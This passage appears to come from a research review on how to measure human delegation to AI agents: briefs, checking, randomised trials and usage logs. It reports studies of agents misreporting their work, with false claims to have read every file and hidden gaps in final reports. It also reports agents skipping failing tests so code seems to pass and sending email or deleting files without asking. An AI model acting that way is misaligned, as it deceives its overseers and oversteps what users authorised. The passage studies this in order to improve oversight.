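For single items, researchers can sort errors into delegation errors and execution errors using the answers the person and the AI each gave alone. A failed long task is harder to diagnose. The person may have chosen an unsuitable task, written a poor brief or missed an obvious fault, or the agent may have done bad work from a good brief. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to vary one part of the process while holding the others fixed.

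| Part | What to hold fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | The agent and the range of tasks | Expected extra cost over the cheapest option |
| Brief | The task and the agent | The agent's success rate, compared with a reference brief |
| Checking | The work under review | Faults caught, sound work rejected and time spent |
| Agent's work | The task and the brief | Quality before any human repairs |

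As with single items, researchers should judge the choice of task by what the person could have known at the time. In the illustration with a loss of 10 hours, researchers who graded by results would count 40% of correct decisions to delegate as mistakes. Asking people how willing they are to delegate cannot replace observing their choices, because Ma and colleagues found that stated willingness was only weakly related to how involved people stayed in the task.

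Briefs are fairly easy to test because an agent can attempt the same task many times. Suppose it succeeds on 60% of attempts with the person's brief and 80% with an expert's. With a loss of 20 hours, the better brief would reduce the expected time for delegating from 4.38 hours to 2.94. Even if that brief took an extra hour to write, delegating would take slightly less time than doing the task by hand. With 20 attempts per brief, the standard error of the 20-point difference would be about 14 points, so a convincing comparison needs closer to 100 attempts with each.

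Researchers can score how well people check work by giving everyone the same work with known faults. Ma and colleagues did something similar after their main task, when they asked participants to improve a plan and evaluate a notebook without AI. Everyone started from the same plan and notebook, so differences in their corrections could not come from some people getting better help than others.

A test of how well people check work should include sound work as well as faulty work, because people can catch every fault by rejecting everything. Neither the cost rule nor the model by Huang and colleagues counts false alarms. If the person in the illustration rejected 10% of the agent's good work and redid it, this would add 0.6 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.24 hours on average. With a loss of 10 hours, that would cancel more than half of the gain from delegating.

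An agent's work is hard to grade when a task has no single right answer, but researchers can instead look at what people do with it. *Kolab* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded the screens of 50 professionals for 115 hours as they worked with agents on problems from their own jobs. Annotators labelled 692 responses to the agents' output. People used 65.9% of the outputs as they were, changed 19.1% and rejected 15.0%.

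Many of these responses took place outside the chat. An architect, for example, asked for a floor plan and then rebuilt it in design software, keeping the zoning but correcting the lobby and storage areas. The conversation alone would not have shown how much of the plan the architect kept.

Later use still doesn't prove that the work was good. In Ma and colleagues' study, participants handed in flawed notebooks containing work that they had accepted but an expert would have rejected. Acceptance is most useful alongside an independent grade, because together they show how much bad work got past the person's check.

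### Taking part in planning and execution

People can also share a task with an agent by editing its plan or supervising its steps. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both in an experiment with 248 people. Each person worked through six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The design is still useful because it included separate scores for the plan, the execution and the person's trust in each.

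The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan, one could approve or change each action, one could do both, and one could do neither. The table shows how often the agent's actions led to the correct result.

| | Agent acts alone | Person supervises actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plans alone | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

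None of the differences in these averages was statistically significant, but the effects on some tasks were larger. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one of them. No one succeeded with that plan, while 10% to 13% succeeded when they could edit it. In the alarm task, the plan was sound, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from about 92% to about 78%. In the trip-planning task, the plan was also sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Supervising the agent's actions raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%.

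Taking part in a stage therefore helped when the agent had made a mistake there, but could do harm otherwise. The group that took part in both stages also needed about 10 extra minutes in a study meant to last half an hour, and found the work more demanding. An average gain of two percentage points would seldom justify the extra time and effort.

The trust scores help explain why people intervened in the wrong places. Among participants who could not edit the plans, about 87% trusted the three flawed plans and about 87% trusted the three sound ones, so they could not tell the two kinds apart. Being able to edit the plans or supervise the actions did not make people's trust more accurate.

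However, the score for trust in a plan can penalize correct judgments and reward wrong ones. He et al. asked people whether carrying out the plan could give a correct result, but scored their answers against experts' grades of the plan itself. The credit card plan had a mediocre grade but worked 78% of the time when the agent ran it alone, so people who trusted it lost the point even though they were often right. The trip plan had a perfect grade but worked 6% of the time, so people who trusted it gained the point even though they were nearly always wrong. It would be better to compare trust in a plan with how often that plan succeeds over repeated runs.

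Every group in this experiment used the agent, so the results show how much to involve people once they have delegated, but not whether they should have delegated these tasks. Setting an alarm by hand, for instance, would probably have been faster than reviewing a plan for it.

### Why an agent's report of completion is not an outcome

The easiest way to score delegated work is to accept the agent's statement that it has finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. The researchers gave agents running on 12 models a set of files to review, for tasks such as auditing a billing service's security or checking mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window, and the researchers recorded which ones the agent opened.

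In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent ended by explicitly claiming to have read everything. In another 27.5%, it did not mention the unread files, and it admitted to them in only one in five. The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

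The agents made 409 false claims of a complete review and covered every file in 366 runs. Even if they had claimed completeness in all 366, fewer than half of their claims would have been true, which limits how far a person could have trusted one.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, agents that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58%, and agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%. The last group had at least warned the user to keep looking. An honest report of poor work can be more useful than a confident report of somewhat better work, because the user is more likely to catch the failure.

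In a further experiment with six models, requiring the main agent to delegate parts of the review to subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, every model hid the gap in its final report at least 83% of the time.

The exact rates may not apply to other work. There were only five tasks, and the researchers designed them to demand thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. A language model also judged whether each report was misleading, although it could check the report against a computed list of unread files. Whatever the exact rates, if agents sometimes report work they have not done, a success rate based on their reports will overstate p.

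Relying on such reports is also the same as delegating without a check. In the illustration with a loss of 10 hours, skipping the check raises the total from 3.58 hours to 4.5. Working by hand is then better than trusting the report, although delegating and checking is better than both. Researchers should grade the result itself, such as the defects found or the program's behaviour in tests that the agent didn't write. They should also keep recording errors long enough to catch those that appear late.

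### Doing comparable tasks both ways

The hardest number to obtain is how long the task would have taken without the agent. Timing the same person on a long task both with and without the agent isn't a fair comparison, because the second attempt would benefit from the first. Researchers can instead collect a list of similar tasks and randomly choose which ones people do with AI.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 software developers, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The recorded time included revisions made after another developer had reviewed the code, so it captured some of the time spent on checking and repair.

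Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement remains a strong reason not to rely on people's own estimates of time saved.

The result also bears on how well people choose when to use AI. Developers could ignore the tools on any task, so having the option would not have slowed them down if they had used AI only where it saved time. Unless the experiment itself slowed them down, they must have used AI on many tasks where it made them slower. Choosing a slower method can be reasonable if it takes less effort, but their forecasts and later estimates suggest that most did not know they were slower.

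Other evidence suggests that the amount people hand over matters. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that people who used AI for single steps worked much as they would have without it. Those who used it for whole tasks spent their time reviewing and debugging instead of building, and became slower. The study attributes the slowdown partly to checking and correction, and partly to people with less expertise being more likely to hand over everything. Because people chose how to use AI, the comparison cannot separate the two causes, but randomly assigning people to each approach could.

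Random assignment becomes harder as agents improve. The research organisation METR (2026) repeated its developer experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part before, and 4% less for new recruits. The 95% confidence intervals for the change in time were −38% to +9% and −15% to +9% respectively, so neither estimate rules out a slowdown.

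METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Some were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which people expected delegation to help most. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made this worse.

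Agents also make time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The cost rule is based on the hours a person spends on briefing, checking and repairs, not on the total time from start to finish. Screen recordings, or a short interview soon after the work, can help separate the two.

METR's suggested remedies include shorter experiments with higher pay and a return to fixed tasks that the researchers choose. Fixed tasks prevent people from holding back the ones they would most like to delegate, but may be less like their ordinary work. To judge people's choices as well as the tools, researchers could ask participants which tasks they would delegate before randomly assigning each task to be done with or without the agent. If the tasks they would delegate take less time with the agent and the others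 take less time by hand, the participants know what to delegate. If the agent's advantage is the same for both groups of tasks, their choices are no better than chance, even if using the agent saves time overall.

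## What records of agent use can and cannot show

Event logs from agent software are cheaper to collect than data from randomised experiments, and they cover far more tasks. But a log usually begins when someone hands a task to an agent, so it leaves out the tasks people kept for themselves. It also rarely shows whether the finished work was correct.

### What each event might mean

| Event | What it might indicate | What else could cause it |
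|---|---|---|
| Assignment: the person gives the agent a task | They expect the agent to do it well | Time pressure, boredom or an employer's instructions |
| Permission: they let it act without asking | Trust based on experience | A default setting, or annoyance at constant requests |
| Inspection: they open its work | Careful checking | Curiosity, or a file left open during a phone call |
| Interruption: they stop it midway | They noticed a mistake | A slow agent or a change of plan |
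| Correction: they ask for something different | Poor work | A vague brief, or a new idea prompted by a good draft |
| Taking the task back | The agent failed | The last step was quicker by hand |

If a record shows no sign that someone inspected an agent's work, they may have chosen not to, or the software may have given them no chance to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until about 15 years of family photos had disappeared.

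Few interruptions may mean a reliable agent, an inattentive user or easy tasks. Suppose a user interrupts 4% of an agent's turns, where a turn is the work it does in response to one message. The agent might go wrong on 5% of turns and the user stop it on 80% of those, so that bad work gets through on 1% of all turns. Or it might go wrong on 40% and the user stop it on only 10% of those, so that bad work gets through on 36%. An unreliable agent given only easy tasks would also have few interruptions, so a low rate would not show whether it is ready for harder ones.

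People often give no sign that an AI has failed them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to review 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified a failure in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many users sent only one message, so they had little chance to complain, but even in longer conversations users gave no sign of half the failures. The figure may not apply to agents, which people may watch more closely than they watched these chatbots, but it is still a good reason not to assume that an agent succeeded because the user didn't complain.

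### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to compare people with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

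Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one in advance, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt the agent.

The change in settings could explain the whole rise in interruptions, but something else probably changed as well. If sessions are equally long, and people interrupt 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with automatic approval, then raising the share of sessions with automatic approval from 20% to 40% raises the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%. But such a large gap between the two settings seems unlikely.

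Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some people may simply have changed a setting they disliked. Anthropic acknowledges both explanations. The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

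The reasons for interrupting also varied. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions and found that people were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In 7%, people had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. These last three groups, about a fifth of interruptions, do not necessarily reflect any fault in the agent's work.

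The study doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. As with agreement rates for single decisions, an interruption rate of 9% could mean that people caught most of the agent's mistakes or hardly any.

Independent logs partly match Anthropic's findings. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Developers interrupted Claude Code on 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification on only about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic had found that it asked questions more often than people interrupted it. The two studies had different users and may also have counted questions differently.

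After about 46% of prompts, the developers corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported that something had failed. A company that logged only interruptions would miss nearly all of these objections.

How much of an agent's work people keep is also hard to interpret. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's output when it wrote practically all the code they saved to the project, compared with 55.9% when people and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's work may have been better or the developers less critical. Code from the almost fully automated sessions also introduced about three times as many security flaws per line, so weaker scrutiny is probably part of the explanation, although the tasks may also have differed.

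### Corrections that leave no trace

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, for cases where a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118. In 90.67% of these, the conversation did not show whether anyone had solved the problem. In 91.49% of the 1,504 cases with a visible solution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 5.52% the developer took over.

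The last figure is probably too low, because it includes only developers who told the agent they were taking over. A developer who fixes a line in the editor without mentioning it leaves no record in the chat. These unreported fixes also distort the recorded mix of problems. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38.33% of the cases and wrote faulty code in 17.82%, but developers are more likely to complain about an ignored instruction than about a small bug they can fix themselves.

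A recorded attempt to take control from an agent may have failed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* has a category for cases where a person tries to stop or override an agent but does not regain control. A log should therefore include anything the agent did after the person pressed "stop".

Whole sessions can also be missing. SWE-chat includes only developers who install a logging tool and save its records with their code. *AgentLogs* (2026) notes that this makes successful sessions more likely to be included. The average session in SWE-chat scored 73.2 out of 100 for success. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if people had abandoned 10% of all sessions without leaving a record, and each of those deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 65.9. *AgentLogs* reduces this problem by including sessions on the code-hosting site GitHub whatever their outcome, even those that ended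 in an error.

### Analysing the sequence of events

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) argues that a final label such as "delegated" or "verified" leaves out most of what a person did. The paper starts from an online study in which 56 people each completed seven questions about short videos, for a total of 392 trials. After seeing an AI's answer, participants rated their trust and said whether, on a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the result, or delegate fully.

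Participants chose to check in 58.7% of trials and to delegate fully in 12.2%. Even when they rated their trust at 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, they kept some control in 79.3% of trials. But they tended to delegate more when they trusted the AI more than they usually did.

Participants said what they intended to do, but none of them actually handed over a task. The study may overestimate how often people would check, because checking takes time in real work and participants only had to say they would do it.

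Chiatti and colleagues propose that future studies record a "delegation trace" with three parts:

- scope, meaning how much of the task the person hands over and how central that part is
- oversight, meaning what they inspect, revise or test afterwards
- recovery, meaning whether they notice a problem and take back control, and what happens as a result.

Suppose two people ask an agent to summarise a recorded lecture, and both open the recording before submitting the summary. One replays a doubtful passage, finds a mistake and rewrites a paragraph. The other closes the recording after two seconds. Both could be labelled "verified", but the sequence of events would distinguish them. The researchers also want to record time pressure, the stakes and how capable people think the AI is, because these affect how to interpret the same behaviour. Someone who delegates a large part of a task and steps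 in promptly may oversee the agent better than someone who delegates a small part and never looks at it.

This is a sensible way to study supervision, but the researchers have not yet built or tested it. A trace also would not show whether the rewritten paragraph was better than the original, so someone would have to grade both versions.

### Failures that people may not notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, built a list of failure categories from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities. They first found 120 posts that described a failure and sorted them by hand. They then used a language model to look for missing categories in larger samples, and reviewed its suggestions until no new categories appeared. The final list has 23 categories in seven groups. They used a model to apply the list to all the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them.

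| Group | Example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an instruction or an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports actions it never took | 17.3% |
| Limits of authority | Takes a serious step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Flatters the user or sounds too certain | 6.8% |
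| Exposure of information | Reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Skips a failing test so that the code seems to pass | 1.9% |

The shares reflect what people post about, which may differ greatly from how often agents fail. The researchers also left out failures from lack of ability, such as being unable to solve a coding problem. The list therefore covers how agents carry out work, and a log limited to these categories would miss many wrong results.

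The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. When asked for an example of a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each person then read scenarios for five categories, and every category was familiar to at least one person. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. Asking users to recall failures will therefore produce a very incomplete list.

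Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability across the categories. The severe failures they expected to be hard to spot included bypassing a security control, taking a serious step without asking, and reporting work that never happened. These are opinions about written scenarios, so they do not show how often people miss such failures in practice. Only 1 of 14 people reported experiencing a leak of information, which could mean that leaks are rare or that people are unaware of them.

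Researchers can find some of these failures in a log without the user's help. Timestamps can reveal an agent repeating the same steps without making progress, and comparing its final report with the files it opened can expose a false claim to have read everything. Cases where an agent exceeded its authority are harder to find, because users seldom write down everything they have and have not authorised.

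### Why regret and preference do not measure quality

People can object to an action even when the result is good. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send email. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without showing the student the message first. Students rated the result fairly successful, at 3.70 out of 5, but their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 objected to the missing confirmation, including one who acknowledged telling the agent to send the email.

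Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without authorisation, whatever the quality of its work. The evidence for it is indirect, because students did not rate their regret. The researchers inferred it partly from answers to a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, and that wording invites criticism. The email task also had the lowest success rating of the five, so the quality of the agent's work may have contributed to the regret.

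Regret would be a poor measure of quality in any case. Someone may regret a good email that went out too soon and feel fine about a report whose errors they never found. People also may not mind much when a failure makes extra work for them. One participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues threw away an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, but rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

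Preferences are even less direct evidence of results. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 289 US adults gave 2,601 ratings of how much of a described task they would want an AI to do. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), the averages ranged from 1.51 for mental health and emotional support to 2.40 for travel. People wanted more automation if they trusted the AI, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. Nobody did the tasks, so the ratings cannot show whether an AI would be better at planning travel than at giving emotional support.

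Stated preferences may also change once an agent acts. Communication had the second-highest average in the survey, and 25.3% of its ratings favoured handing over the entire task. The students' reaction to the email suggests that some of the people who gave those ratings would still want to see a message before it was sent. Companies have good reasons to record regret and preference, since people may stop using an agent that makes them feel they have lost control. But companies should record both separately from whether the work succeeded.

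### A procedure for a usable log

A company could make its logs much more informative by adding six things:

1. Record the type of task, and include tasks that people considered delegating but kept.
2. Before work starts, note the stakes, such as the hours a missed failure would cost and whether anyone could undo the damage.
3. Ask the person for the percentage chance that the agent will succeed, before they see any of its work.
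4. Record the time they spend checking and repairing the work, including time outside the agent's own software.
5. Record the final outcome, using a definition chosen in advance and allowing enough time for late errors to appear.
6. Have someone else check a random sample of tasks without knowing whether the user accepted the work.

The measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among users with at least intermediate expertise in the task, 91% to 92% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 28% to 33% were successes backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Even the stricter measure doesn't show whether the code proved useful, and it may favour people who habitually confirm that they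 got what they wanted.

The random sample matters most, because people can accept faulty results and reject good ones. Suppose people delegate 1,000 tasks, expect the agent to succeed on 85% of them and accept 850 of the results. The acceptance rate matches their expectations. Reviewers then check 100 of the accepted results and find faults in 20, which suggests about 170 faulty results among the 850. They also check 50 of the 150 rejected results and find faults in 45, which suggests about 135 faulty results among the 150. Together, these estimates suggest that about 305 results were faulty and that the agent succeeded on about 70% of the tasks, not the 85% people expected.

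The agent therefore failed on about 305 tasks and succeeded on about 70%, well below the 85% that people expected. People caught 135 of the failures, or 44%. The 95% interval for the number of faulty results they accepted is wide, roughly 100 to 240, but even at the lower end the agent would have succeeded on only about 76% of tasks. The success rate and the share of failures caught are two of the numbers used in the cost rule for delegating, and neither can be calculated from the acceptance rate alone.
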